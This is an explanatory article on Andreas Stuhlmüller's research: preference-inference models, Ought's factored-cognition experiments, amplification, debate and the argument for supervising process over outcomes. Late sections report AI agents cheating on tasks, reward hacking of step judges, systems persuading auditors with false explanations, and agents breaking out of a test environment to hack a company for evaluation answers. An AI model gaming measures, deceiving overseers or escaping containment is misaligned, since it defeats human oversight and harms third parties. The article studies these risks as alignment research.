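# Andreas Stuhlmüller on factored cognition and process supervision

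## From modelling human preferences to dividing up reasoning (to 2018)

Andreas Stuhlmüller is a cognitive scientist and the chief executive of Elicit, a company that makes AI tools for scientific research. Before Elicit, he co-founded Ought, a nonprofit that studied how machine learning could help people think. At both, he has worked on how people can trust AI systems on questions whose answers nobody can check, or can't check in time to be useful, such as whether a policy will still look wise in thirty years. Stuhlmüller argues that people can rely on an AI system for such questions only if they can check the steps that led to its answer. Much therefore depends on whether hard thinking can be divided into steps small enough for somebody to check, which nobody knew when he took up the question.

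Stuhlmüller took his doctorate at MIT, where he worked with Josh Tenenbaum, and did research at Stanford with Noah Goodman, by his own account on the Foresight Institute's *Andreas Stuhlmüller* page. Goodman and Tenenbaum advised his thesis, *Modeling cognition with probabilistic programs*, and Elicit's *Our team* page credits him as a co-creator of WebPPL, a programming language for models of this kind. He writes on his home page that the question behind his work is how people can better solve their problems, and that machines could be much better at answering hard questions once someone poses them formally. In the mid-2010s he and his colleagues tried to formally pose the question of what a person wants.

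### Reading preferences off choices

A probabilistic program is a computer program that makes random choices as it runs. The textbook chapter *Generative models* explains the idea with a coin flip. Each run of the program returns a sample, heads or tails, and the tally of a thousand runs approximates a probability distribution, so the program also describes that distribution. Such programs are useful because one can fix the result and infer what probably happened earlier in the run. For example, if three fair coins show exactly two heads, the first coin is heads in two of the three possible outcomes, so the probability that it came up heads is 2/3. WebPPL can work that out from the program alone. The same method can infer a person's preferences from their behaviour, with the preferences in place of the coins and the observed choices in place of the total number of heads.

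Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2016), in *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, teach this method in an online book, agentmodels for short, with code that readers can run in the browser. Owain Evans was then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute; John Salvatier and Daniel Filan were the other co-authors. Their basic model of a chooser is the softmax rule:

P(action) ∝ exp(α × expected utility)

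Expected utility is how good an action's consequences are on average, by the chooser's own lights. The number α sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At α = 0 the choice is random, and as α grows without limit the person always picks the best. Bayes' rule then runs the model backwards:

P(preferences | choices) ∝ P(choices | preferences) × P(preferences)

For example, suppose α = 1 and a person prefers either A to B or B to A, with a utility of 2 for the favourite and 0 for the other. An observer initially thinks the two cases equally likely. Someone who prefers A picks it with probability e²/(e² + 1), about 88%, while someone who prefers B picks A about 12% of the time. After seeing the person choose A once, the observer is therefore about 88% confident that they prefer A. A second choice of A multiplies the odds by e² again, raising that confidence to about 98%. If the second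 choice were B instead, it would return to 50%.

The weakness of α is that it treats every departure from the best option as random, when people's mistakes are often systematic. The book gives the example of Fred, who smokes every day, knows what smoking does to him and keeps trying to quit. An observer who applies the softmax rule to Fred's behaviour will grow more and more confident that he wants to smoke.

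Hyperbolic discounting is a regular mistake in which a person values a future reward at its full value divided by (1 + delay). Suppose someone can choose between a reward of 6 now and a reward of 10 after two periods. The 10 is worth only 10/3, about 3.3, to them now, so they take the 6. If both rewards are delayed by five more periods, the 6 is worth 6/6 = 1 and the 10 is worth 10/8 = 1.25, so they choose the 10. A consistent discounter reduces a reward's value by the same proportion each period, so delaying both rewards equally would never change their choice. An observer who assumes consistency would conclude from the first choice that the 10 isn't worth the wait to this person, and would have to treat the second choice as a slip.

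Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built this bias into the model, along with false beliefs. In their examples, set on a small map of restaurants, Alice and Beth have similar tastes and both discount hyperbolically. Alice is "naive", meaning that she plans as if her future self will weigh things as she does now, from a distance. She sets off for the Vegetarian Cafe by the shortest route, which passes a donut shop, and ends up eating donuts. Beth is "sophisticated" and foresees that she would give in at the donut shop, so she takes a longer route that avoids it and reaches the cafe.

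The program jointly infers the walker's utilities, beliefs, noise level and strength of discounting from a walk like these, along with whether the walker is naive, sophisticated or free of the bias. Alice's walk supports the fairly precise conclusion that she is either very erratic, or naive and prefers the cafe to the donuts, but not by enough to resist them. Beth's walk remains ambiguous if she might not know that the noodle shop along her route is closed, since she may have wanted noodles all along.

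Alice is invented, so Evans and colleagues could not check the model against her true preferences. They instead compared it with people who looked at the same walks. Given good evidence that the walker liked the cafe, 120 people rated temptation highest of four explanations for both routes. Smaller groups of 31 and 40 wrote their own explanations without that evidence. Their three leading explanations matched the model's, with false beliefs and plain preference ranked above temptation in both cases.

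The last comparison bears most directly on preferences. Fifty people saw three episodes in which one walker ended up at a donut shop twice and at the cafe once, by Beth's detour. The model gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the cafe, and 54% of the people thought so too. Evans and colleagues put the margin on that second figure at 7 points either way, which includes an even split, so the result is poor evidence that people lean towards the cafe. It is better evidence that they don't simply count visits, since nearly everyone would then have said the walker preferred the donut shop. The comparison is limited as a check on the method because it tests the model against other people's guesses, and Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard among their priorities for further work.

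Assuming the wrong bias can also make predictions inaccurate. In an example from the book, someone has about ten days to finish a task, puts it off every day and does it at the last moment. With two days left, a model that assumes consistent planning infers from the delay that the person doesn't care about the task, and gives a probability of 0.005 that they will do it. A model that allows for naive discounting gives about 0.2. Once the person does the task, the first model can explain the behaviour only if the person cared a great deal about the task and acts almost at random.

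None of this shows what Alice would think about food after a month of reading and argument. In the model, she has a fixed set of utilities, and any departure from them counts as error or bias. The model does not account for someone who reflects and changes their mind about what is worth wanting. If a person has never thought a question through, there may be no behaviour to learn from.

### Supervising the thinking

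Ought studied deliberation itself. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, recommended $525,000 for the new organisation, which planned research on "deliberation and amplification". In one early project, Predicting Slow Judgments, participants judged how likely various political claims and rough numerical estimates were to be true, then judged them again with more time to think. Stuhlmüller, Evans and others tested whether algorithms could predict the slow judgments when most of the training data were fast ones. Ought (2018) acknowledged in a July progress update that the project had produced little scientific progress, despite taking about 400 hours of Stuhlmüller's time. The data had flaws, and two researchers who tried to make the predictions by hand did about as well as simple models.

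The main project took a different approach, which Stuhlmüller argued for in a presentation to AI safety researchers in April and May 2018. Most research on general AI, he said, trains a system to succeed at tasks and lets it find its own way of deciding. Yet a system is aligned only if all its thinking serves the task people gave it, and success at the task doesn't reveal whether it does. He proposed supervising the thinking too, by having people reason in small, explicit steps that machines would learn to imitate. Any bad outcome would then have to result from a sequence of steps that people had endorsed, which he called far from a guarantee but a much better place to start.

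In the same presentation he distinguished this plan from the problem of learning human values, which he hoped to postpone. A system that reasons as people do would inherit their uncertainty about values, and nobody would have to settle the theory first.

### What factored cognition is

Factored cognition means solving a hard thinking task by splitting it into small pieces, each done by someone who sees little of the whole. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces it with a thought experiment. With 15 minutes and a computer, you could answer some questions alone. You could answer more if you could also hand tasks to 100 copies of yourself, each with 15 minutes of their own, who work so fast that their answers arrive at once. Your answer would then draw on about 25 hours of thinking. If each copy had 100 copies in turn, the total would pass 2,500 hours, more than a working year, though nobody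 would have thought for longer than 15 minutes. The question is what such a group could and couldn't work out.

Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from March 2018, classifies ways to organise the crowd. It mostly reviews work by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who sat on Ought's board. The simplest arrangement gives the whole question to one worker, so it solves only what a person can solve in 15 minutes. A relay, in which each worker improves the last one's notes and passes them on, does better. Recursion goes further by letting every worker send sub-questions to other workers, who may ask their own.

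The worked example is 351 × 5019. The first worker asks for 300 × 5019 and gets 1,505,700, then asks for 50 × 5019 and gets 250,950. Finally, the worker asks for the sum of these and 5,019, and reports 1,761,669. Each worker sees only a "workspace" with one question, the sub-questions asked so far and their answers. Nothing else passes between workers, so the written record contains everything one worker learned from another.

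A book or a list of a million entries is too long to include as plain text in a 15-minute job, so Ought adds pointers, short labels that stand for larger data. A worker can open a pointer to read its contents or pass it on unopened. With recursion and pointers, the scheme can carry out any computation. Stuhlmüller correctly concluded in his presentation that if such a crowd fails at a problem, it will be because people working in short, isolated stints couldn't come up with the right procedure, not because they couldn't run it.

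A second worry, which Ought notes, is that the chance of at least one bad answer rises with the number of workers. As an illustration, if each of 101 workers independently has a 1% chance of error, all of them get it right only about 36% of the time. With two layers of helpers and some 10,000 workers, at least one error is almost certain. The taxonomy offers partial remedies. Later workers can revise old workspaces, or inspect the whole tree of questions for faults that no single worker could see. But Ought concedes that dividing the inspection of a huge tree into 15-minute pieces is itself a hard problem.

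Stuhlmüller expected trouble with problems that require long study. A problem halfway through a mathematics textbook assumes a reader who has spent weeks building up concepts. Strangers working for fifteen minutes each would need something written down to replace those weeks of learning, and he said it wasn't entirely clear to him how that would work. In notes on what he would change about the presentation, he also narrowed the term "factored cognition" to the research question of whether, and how, complex thinking can be split into small, meaningful pieces, and said that it isn't a way of aligning AI on its own.

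### Iterated amplification and debate

The alignment proposal that needs a favourable answer is Christiano's iterated amplification. It goes in rounds:

1. A person answers questions with the help of assistants, who at first are other people. The team is more capable than the person alone, but slower.
2. Engineers train an AI model to give the answers that the team would give. The model is fast.
3. The person now works with several copies of the model as assistants, and this new team can tackle harder questions.
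4. Engineers train a new model on the new team's answers, and the cycle repeats.

Training reduces the number of workers needed. Without it, if each person has two helpers, each helper has two more, and so on, ten levels of help take 2,047 workers. Training a new model each round keeps every team to at most three members, and after ten rounds the last model should answer roughly as the full tree would.

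The first and third steps depend on factored cognition. If a person with helpers can't split a question usefully, the team is no better than the person, and the model trained on it learns nothing new. In *Capability amplification*, Paul Christiano thought this part was less tractable than the other research problems he had outlined. The training steps carry a separate risk for anyone who wants to check the reasoning. The model learns only which answers the tree gives to which questions. It doesn't reproduce the steps, so the record that let people inspect the human tree is lost. Stuhlmüller acknowledged this in his notes, and looked to research on the inner workings of neural networks to confirm that a model had copied its teachers faithfully. In 2018 he thought machine learning was well short of what the training step would need in any rich domain.

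In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for competing answers in front of a human judge, and training rewards the winner. Each attacks the part of the other's case that looks weakest, so the dispute narrows from the main question to one sub-claim, then to a part of that, until it reaches something the judge can assess. In the ten-level tree, the judge follows a single path of eleven questions and skips the other two thousand or so. The systems have to find a good way to split the question, which people do in iterated amplification, and each system has a reason to expose the other's bad splits. Debate still requires a case that can be split into pieces a person can assess, and it must be easier to win with a true answer than with a false one.

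Both proposals therefore rested on an untested assumption. Ought's *Networks of Workspaces* chooses a design for a first system, with recursion, pointers and workspaces that later workers can edit. By July 2018 contractors had built two open-source prototypes, a web app (Mosaic) and a command-line tool (Patchwork), but Ought had run only informal trials with one user at a time. It conceded that it should already have tried several people at once, to learn how much harder it is to divide up a problem when the workers are truly isolated from one another. It planned to run such a trial with about five participants in the next two months.

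## Testing factored cognition with people (2018–2020)

Ought had planned for a human manager to assign work when several people worked on one tree of questions, but the manager found this harder than expected. Zak Miller, a web developer, therefore built a scheduler into Mosaic. It kept two people from working in the same workspace at once and held each question back until its sub-questions had answers. Ought could then run its first trials with groups.

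### Reading questions in 90-second pieces

In November and December 2018, Ought ran seven one-hour sessions online. Each had 7 to 10 participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a nonprofit that works on AI alignment) and similar organisations. In all but one session they worked on reading questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Most sessions had a time limit, generally 90 seconds per workspace. The limit forced people to divide the work, but it also made them frantic, which may have made the problems harder than necessary. Ought came to prefer a limit on text, such as 400 characters in and out of each workspace.

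Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours when the work was divided, so the groups finished only a few in their one-hour sessions. Ought responded by adding "oracles", participants with full background information and no time limit, to answer the sub-questions that were least useful for learning about decomposition. The other participants could then work on the doubtful parts of a tree, but these sessions no longer tested whether isolated workers could complete the whole tree.

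Stuhlmüller hesitated to draw conclusions. If pressed, he said, factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". He felt confident that participants could learn to solve the SAT questions reliably with more practice and time. But he thought the sessions had probably not reached the core difficulty. That seems right, since an SAT passage contains most of what a reader needs to answer the question. The sessions therefore didn't test his worry about problems that take weeks of study.

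Meanwhile Derek Elkins, a research engineer at Ought, built a successor to Patchwork called Affable. It stores what a person does in a workspace and repeats those actions when the same situation recurs. Elkins tried it on the lambda calculus, a small formal language of functions that can express any computation. He worked through the question "What does [expression] evaluate to?" for two short expressions. Affable could then handle every other expression without him, including ones that loop forever. The test confirmed in working software that such trees can carry out any computation, but Elkins was following a procedure that computer scientists already knew. It didn't show whether people who each work on a small piece of a problem could find a procedure themselves.

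### Puzzles in ten-minute turns

Relay, which Ben Goldhaber built and ran for Ought, had people work in sequence instead of in a tree. Each person worked on a puzzle for ten minutes and then left, and the next person took over the notes and code. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website of problems that require some mathematical insight and a working program. A simple one is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers.

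Ought reported that by the end of 2018, 98 people had signed up and made 281 attempts at 40 puzzles, about 47 hours of work in all. They solved four. Each puzzle got an average of seven turns, or about 70 minutes, while a player working alone would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes. Many of the chains were therefore too short to reach an answer, even if the handovers had not slowed the work, so the low number of solutions is not a clear failure.

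Differences in skill also make the result harder to interpret. Some participants couldn't have solved these puzzles alone, so a chain might have failed because of its players rather than because the work was divided. When a chain succeeded, one strong player could have worked out the whole answer in a single turn. To separate the effects of skill and decomposition, Ought would have had to compare relay teams with similar people working alone on similar puzzles, and it ran no rigorous comparison of that kind.

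A later write-up on LessWrong, a discussion forum, gives slightly higher totals of 103 volunteers and 48 hours, with the same four solutions. It concludes that inexperienced players are probably less efficient in relay than alone. The longest chain passed through 41 players and failed with a one-line bug still in the code, which was hard to find in ten minutes. On another puzzle, the players quickly built on each other's work and got the right answer. One participant recalled sometimes spending a whole turn reading the problem and a ten-page document of earlier attempts. The same participant made the most progress when the notes left a clear next step that didn't require understanding the whole puzzle, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

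### From producing answers to judging them

Mosaic and Relay both tested factored generation, in which people divide the work of producing an answer. In March 2019 Ought switched to factored evaluation, in which they divide the work of judging someone else's answers. For example, instead of listing the nouns in a sentence, participants would choose the better of two proposed lists.

Ought made the switch partly because checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as with a completed Sudoku. When people had to produce the answer themselves, any interesting task needed an enormous tree. Ought also saw little point in rebuilding an ability from fragments when experts already had it. The last reason was that a model that can't copy a demonstration exactly needs feedback on which of its imperfect attempts are better. Judgments between answers provide that feedback, and engineers can use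 them as a reward. Stuhlmüller described the change as moving the training step of iterated amplification from imitation to reinforcement learning, which trains on rewards.

In his 2018 presentation, Stuhlmüller had wanted people to supervise the thinking itself, in small steps. The switch to factored evaluation gave that up, since an expert can reach an answer by any means and the judges check only the case that the experts make for it. In a June 2019 talk, he explained why experts' work is hard to check. The results of a decision may take ten years or more to appear, and people can't follow all of an expert's reasoning because they went to the expert for knowledge they don't have.

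In the new design, a judge had to decide, for example, what a music reviewer thought of an album. The judge could read at most 650 characters, which was never enough for the whole review. Two experts had read all of it. One tried to help the judge, while the other tried to get the judge to accept a plausible but wrong answer. The judge could ask up to six questions, and both experts answered each one. A different judge then had to decide which of the two answers was honest, using the same process, and this repeated until a judge could decide without asking any questions. Nobody could lie about what the review said or where a quotation came from, so every dispute could be traced back to text that both sides accepted.

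Stuhlmüller's example in the talk was Project Habakkuk, a British wartime plan to build an aircraft carrier from pykrete, a mixture of ice and wood pulp. Asked whether it could have worked, one expert says the approach had fundamental problems, and the other says it could have worked if military commanders hadn't opposed it. Both answers sound plausible to someone who has never heard of the project. One argument for the second answer is that the television programme *MythBusters* built a boat out of pykrete. The next judge asks how strong that argument is and hears that the presenters doubted it would work at scale. Another judge asks whether they really did and gets two quotations from the article. Only one mentions such doubts, so the judge can choose correctly without understanding the project.

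By October 2019 Ought had not shown that this worked reliably. One tree ran for over two months, with 42 sub-questions and 195 assignments for 22 people, and still had no answer to its top question. Ought then let the two experts agree to follow a single path down the tree and concede the rest, much as in debate. Careless mistakes were also a problem, because a judge who misread one question could let the malicious expert win. Ought planned to give each piece to several people and let them vote.

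Ought had also hoped that participants would discover good ways to question the experts as they tried to win. Many of the tactics they found suited only the rules of the game or the music reviews, so Ought decided to have its own staff devise strategies and test them on single-layer trees. In his June talk, Stuhlmüller had hoped for "relatively conclusive evidence" for limited sets of questions within about a year.

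### Film reviews, one step at a time

Ought published its most careful trial, an experiment with claim trees, in January 2020. An expert read a film review by the critic Roger Ebert and wrote a main claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, with at least 90% confidence either way. The expert then added subclaims to support the main claim, and quotations to support the subclaims. A second expert chose quotations that might undermine each step. Participants saw one step without the rest of the tree or the review, and estimated how likely the claim was to be true given the support for it. At least four people judged each step.

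To reach a verdict, Ought compared a chosen percentile of the estimates for each step with a threshold, and counted the main claim as true only if every step passed. This weakest-link rule suits somebody who worries most about accepting false claims, since one visible flaw is enough to reject a claim. But it also rejects a true claim whenever judges wrongly doubt one step, which happens more often in larger trees. For example, if each sound step has a 90% chance of passing, a sound tree with four steps passes about 66% of the time, and one with twenty steps about 12%.

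Ought analysed 49 trees, 24 with true main claims and 25 with false ones. It collected 2,722 judgments on three versions of the trees. At depth 0 judges saw only the main claim, at depth 1 they also saw quotations, and at depth 2 there were subclaims in between, with 4.2 steps per tree on average. The best depth-2 result was:

| | Accepted as true | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| True claims | 10 | 14 |
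| False claims | 1 | 24 |

Three standard measures follow from these counts:

- Precision, the share of accepted claims that were true, is 10/(10 + 1) = 0.91.
- Recall, the share of true claims that the judges accepted, is 10/(10 + 14) = 0.42.
- Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that were right, is (10 + 24)/49 = 0.69.

Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 25/49, or 0.51. If Ought had fixed the percentile and threshold beforehand, chance alone would produce a split this favourable less than once in 500 tries. But it chose them after seeing the data, to get the highest recall with precision above 80%. The winning combination was the 1st percentile and a threshold of 23%, so a claim passed only if nearly the lowest estimate for every step was above 23%. Other settings gave worse results from the same judgments:

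| Percentile | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 1st | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

The depth-0 judges' scores show how much such fitting can inflate a result. These judges had no evidence, and when they had to guess true or false they judged only 20 of 51 claims correctly. When Ought fitted the settings for them in the same way, their precision was 1.0, because they accepted only two claims and both happened to be true. Their accuracy was 0.55, the same as the depth-2 judges' accuracy at the least favourable setting in the table.

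The comparison between depth 1 and depth 2 matters more for factored cognition, because a depth-1 tree has only one step and doesn't divide the argument. At depth 1, judges saw quotations directly under the main claim and reached an accuracy of 0.65 with fitted settings. Ought couldn't tell whether depth 2 was any better, even though the people judging main claims at depth 2 had the small advantage of seeing more text. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that quotations help people who haven't read a review, but very little that splitting the argument into more steps helps them further.

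Ought also read through the mistakes. One false claim was that a film "features a group of high-school activists". The supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and described "a movie about slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, and mentioned elsewhere that one of them was a college graduate. No short quotation could make that clear, and the second expert had only 200 characters for a rebuttal. In Ought's notation, with q for the quotations and t for the full text, the claims that caused this trouble had

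P(claim | q) > 0.6, but P(claim | q, t) < 0.1.

Judges of such a step could reason well about what they saw and still be wrong. The same limit affected true claims. In one film review, a paragraph made the reviewer's admiration clear, but no single sentence in it gave much information about the film's quality.

Ought expected that larger trees and rebuttals that could make their own claims would help, but it hadn't tried either. It warned against generalising from these trees because its own employees had written the claims and arguments, and had picked claims that suited depth-2 trees. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step, and Ought called the method "brittle in its current form".

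### The argument over the results

Evans shared the experiment on LessWrong, where Wei Dai, who writes about AI alignment, later commented on Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020). Dai wrote that the results "do not seem very conclusive" and asked what had become of the further experiments Ought had talked about. Nobody replied. Dai's description of the results is fair, since the claim-tree experiment had not produced the evidence Stuhlmüller had hoped for.

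John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, went much further in a 2022 post that he called an uncharitable rant and not his considered view. He argued that anyone who has worked at a company already knows that people are bad at dividing up thinking, even when they mean well, because coordination is scarce. He said Relay had confirmed this, citing a participant who told him that the shared notes were mostly useless and that eventually one person would ignore them and solve the whole puzzle in a single turn.

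That account is harsher than the record, which shows that some chains did make progress from player to player. Relay was also a weak test of factored cognition, because players didn't have to split a puzzle into self-contained parts. But Wentworth's broader argument doesn't depend on Relay. One commenter with experience of engineering teams added that ten people can design something better than one person could, but only by constantly explaining things to each other until their understanding overlaps. A hundred people with a tenth of the time each would fail, because a problem in one part often has its best solution in another. The high-school activists are a small example of the same difficulty, since the evidence against the claim was outside the piece the judges saw.

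Dai was also sceptical of such schemes, but he replied that economists trace much of the waste in organisations to people having different interests, and copies of one AI model might not have different interests. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, added that engineers could train one model in an elaborate way of working together and then use it in every position, whereas a company has to train each employee. A hundred rounds of iterated amplification with two helpers each would also approximate a tree of about 2¹⁰⁰ workers, far more than any human organisation has. Wentworth answered that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and that he had seen plenty of coordination problems in startups of about 20 people who shared a goal. He also thought that a persuasive but wrong message could keep passing up a huge tree without anyone intending harm.

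In a comment on *Preface to the Sequence on Factored Cognition*, Shah had already argued that small trials couldn't settle the question. He didn't expect a small number of people to solve hard textbook exercises this way "without any additional tricks", and doubted that Ought did either. Ought had talked from early on about reaching larger trees by automating work or by storing and reusing strategies. Shah thought Ought chose hard tasks because success would support a case for safety, not because failure would rule out factored cognition. Before anyone played Relay, he had also predicted that ten-minute turns would make hard puzzles nearly impossible.

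This reply weakens Wentworth's use of Relay, since a failure that both sides expected is weak evidence for either. But it doesn't support factored cognition. If trials of an affordable size can't provide evidence against very large automated trees, the case for such trees has to rest on other evidence, and in 2020 there was hardly any.

In response, Stuhlmüller mainly questioned the rant format, which leaves other people to correct the errors. A few days later, in August 2022, he gave his own assessment of the experiments during Ought's *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session. He wrote that choosing a suitable task had felt about as hard as choosing the right mechanism. When an experiment failed, Ought often couldn't tell whether the mechanism was at fault or whether a simpler task would have tested it better. The findings seemed to depend heavily on assumptions about the task, and he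 thought they were unlikely to hold up in real use. He gave this as one reason Ought had turned to building a product, Elicit.

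## The case for supervising process, and its tests (from 2022)

In April 2022 Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, a colleague at Ought, explained why they wanted AI systems to reason in checkable steps, in Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. They wrote that the essay contained almost no new ideas, and gave most of the credit for any new ones to Paul Christiano and Jonathan Uesato, a researcher at DeepMind. Their argument has five parts:

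1. Process-based systems can help with tasks for which nobody has outcomes to train on, such as long-range forecasts.
2. In the long run they are safer, because they have no outcome measure to game.
3. Each approach tends to entrench itself once people adopt it, and the outcome-based approach does so more strongly.
4. It is still open which approach the most powerful systems will use.
5. It is therefore crucial to push for process-based training now.

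### The spectrum from process to outcome

A process-based system consists of steps that people can understand, and its developers supervise those steps directly. Developers optimise an outcome-based system end to end on the quality of its final results. The essay's example of an outcome-based system is MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play Go, chess and shogi without human data or built-in rules. One of its three neural networks looks like a model of how the game unfolds. But training adjusts all three together to win games, so that network need not represent the game in a way a person could understand.

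People often trust a result because of the reasoning behind it. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying them. Stuhlmüller and Byun thought that reviews of scientific literature also had to earn trust in this way. Their worked example is a person who wants to know whether iron supplements would help or harm them:

1. Clarify the question, including the kind of iron, the benefits hoped for and how the answer would affect the decision.
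2. Search for candidate papers.
3. For each study, ask whether it addresses the question in similar people, whether it is a randomised trial or a meta-analysis of such trials, and whether its risk of bias is acceptable.
4. Discard any study that fails one of these checks.
5. Combine the remaining studies into an answer that explains the evidence.
6. If no studies remain, relax the question and search again.

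A supervisor can check most of this work without knowing whether iron would help. For example, anyone trained in research methods can tell whether the system was right to count a paper as a randomised trial. The hard part is breaking a long task into short ones that make sense on their own. This is the problem of factored cognition, which Ought's experiments with people had not settled.

Many systems fall between the two extremes. A purely outcome-based business adviser would learn from which past decisions made money, while a purely process-based one would imitate decisions that a supervisor, using AI tools to examine them, thought looked good in advance. In a mixed version, the supervisor would narrow the options to several that looked equally good, and a model would choose among them by predicted long-term results.

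### Questions that supply no outcomes

Outcome-based training has to wait for results. A system that recommends videos can get feedback within minutes on whether people kept watching, but one that predicts the effects of a vaccine over thirty years would get no feedback until the thirty years were up. Stuhlmüller and Byun worried that AI would therefore become much better at holding people's attention and persuading them than at helping them govern or plan. If people could break long tasks into short ones, they could train AI on the short ones.

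The premise about missing data is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show that process-based systems would answer such questions well. A supervisor's approval of every step in a forecast shows only that the forecast meets current standards of good reasoning. In the iron review, experience supports those standards, because researchers have often found that weaker studies misled them where randomised trials did not. Researchers have had far fewer chances to learn such lessons from thirty-year forecasts, so the standards for those are less certain.

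### Removing the measure that a system could game

The safety argument starts from the fact that nobody can specify a goal such as "cause no side effects that we'd dislike if we understood them", so developers train on a proxy, such as people's ratings, which doesn't fully separate what is good from what seems good. As systems become more capable, they get better at raising the proxy by any available means. Stuhlmüller and Byun expected that an outcome-based system would eventually tamper with a sensor or corrupt an institution if that were easier than doing the job. They thought people might avoid this if they understood the role of every component and had good reasons to expect it to fill that role.

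In 2022 they wrote that AI systems were not yet good at gaming people's metrics, which is no longer true. Gray Swan, a security startup, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Averaged over 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 8.0% and 18.6%. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reported the highest rates from the same test, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. It also reported that in July, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

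These figures support the essay's prediction that capable systems would game outcome measures. They don't show that process supervision prevents this, because Gray Swan compares finished models, not training methods. GPT-6.2 Astra's low rate also shows that some models seldom cheat on these tests, though the tracker can't be used to identify which part of their training is responsible.

Supervising steps still relies on a measure. It replaces a score for the final result with judgements of the steps, and a step that looks good to a supervisor may still be bad. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) examined this problem in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, using a version of the idea that he attributed to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. In it, an AI thinks in isolation and proposes a next step. Human auditors check some of the proposals before anyone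 carries them out, and training uses only their verdicts. Byrnes pointed out that each proposal results from thinking that nobody sees. Training would therefore favour explanations that persuade the auditors, including false ones they couldn't check. He still agreed with Karnofsky that this is much less dangerous than rewarding an AI for manipulation that works in the real world.

Byrnes worried more that supervising process would make AI less capable. Suppose an AI is designing an aeroplane and proposes to ask the bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. This may be an excellent idea, but an auditor who hasn't followed the design can't tell it from a thousand similar proposals that would achieve nothing. To judge it, the auditor might have to redo much of the project.

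Byrnes noted that Stuhlmüller and Byun's version relied instead on limiting the hidden computation in each step. They argued that a component with little computation and memory has less room to conceal extensive knowledge. Byrnes replied to this kind of proposal that with steps that small, he would stop worrying about a hidden plan but would doubt that the system could do much of use. His estimate of the lost capability assumed that future AI will learn by reinforcement somewhat as a brain does, and he said that people who expect otherwise could reach different conclusions. For systems made of many small calls to a language model, the dispute is therefore about how much hard thinking can be done in small steps.

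A commenter on the essay doubted that modular systems stay understandable as they grow. They argued that a system optimised for a known outcome in a known environment is probably easier to predict than an equally capable program with thousands of hand-written lines, so people might do better to spend their limited time specifying the outcome. The objection is reasonable where someone can measure the outcome, but it helps little with questions that take thirty years to resolve. It also exposes a gap in the safety argument, since a person may understand each of a thousand components and still fail to foresee what they do together.

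### Which approach entrenches itself

Stuhlmüller and Byun conceded that developers can almost always raise a single overall score by training end to end. Developers can start with a system whose parts have clear roles and then adjust every part to improve the score, but the parts drift from their roles until nobody can interpret them separately. Going back to clear roles would lower the score.

A process-based system might resist this drift. In the essay's scenario, one component suggests changing some weights to improve results. Another rejects the suggestion because it would blur the role of a part that people currently understand. Stuhlmüller and Byun admitted that this defence is narrower than the pull towards outcomes. It protects only individual systems, and it needs a fairly sharp distinction between parts with a clear role and parts without one.

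One commenter asked why the people who run the system would install such an evaluator when they face strong pressure to optimise for results. The essay has no good answer, since the evaluator only enforces a preference that its developers must already have. The commenter thought modular systems were more likely to win on cost. A company that builds robot arms could combine a general vision network with a general action network and share the cost of training them with many other users. That would keep the boundaries between large components, but it wouldn't make the reasoning inside each one easier to check.

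History is also evidence for the outcome-based approach. In computer vision and language processing, researchers began with structured systems and replaced them with end-to-end systems that performed much better. Stuhlmüller and Byun acknowledged this record but didn't think process-based systems had to win completely. They thought people would be in good shape if most systems were largely process-based, with a little outcome-based optimisation, when AI began to transform the world. They also expected that trouble with early advanced systems would make people want process supervision for high-stakes uses, and that people could adopt it only if somebody had already worked out how to do it well.

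The Chinese company DeepSeek later gave practical reasons for rewarding outcomes rather than steps. It trained its reasoning model R1 largely with rewards for correct final answers in fields such as mathematics and programming. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it listed models that reward individual steps among its unsuccessful attempts. Steps in general reasoning were hard to define, and it was hard to tell whether an intermediate step was correct, because automatic labels were unreliable and human labelling was too slow to scale up. A model that scores steps also invited reward hacking, and retraining it to keep up took extra computing power.

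DeepSeek's last reason is the most damaging to the safety argument, because it means a system can game a judge of steps, not only a judge of results. The first two concern cost, and they matter less where there is no final answer to reward. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions about how well the training data cover the possible cases, learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from steps. That weakens the view that feedback on steps is inherently more efficient, but the theorem has a similar limit, since it applies only when there are outcomes to learn from.

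### Ought's test on scientific papers

Ought tried the approach on a task like the iron review. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes how a developer can build a program out of many calls to a language model and improve it step by step. Stuhlmüller was a co-author and ran one of the three case studies. The developer starts with a simple decomposition, such as finding the most relevant passage and then answering from it. The developer then runs the program on papers with known answers, traces each failure to the step that caused it, and improves that step, perhaps by splitting it further or adding examples. This cycle is then repeated.

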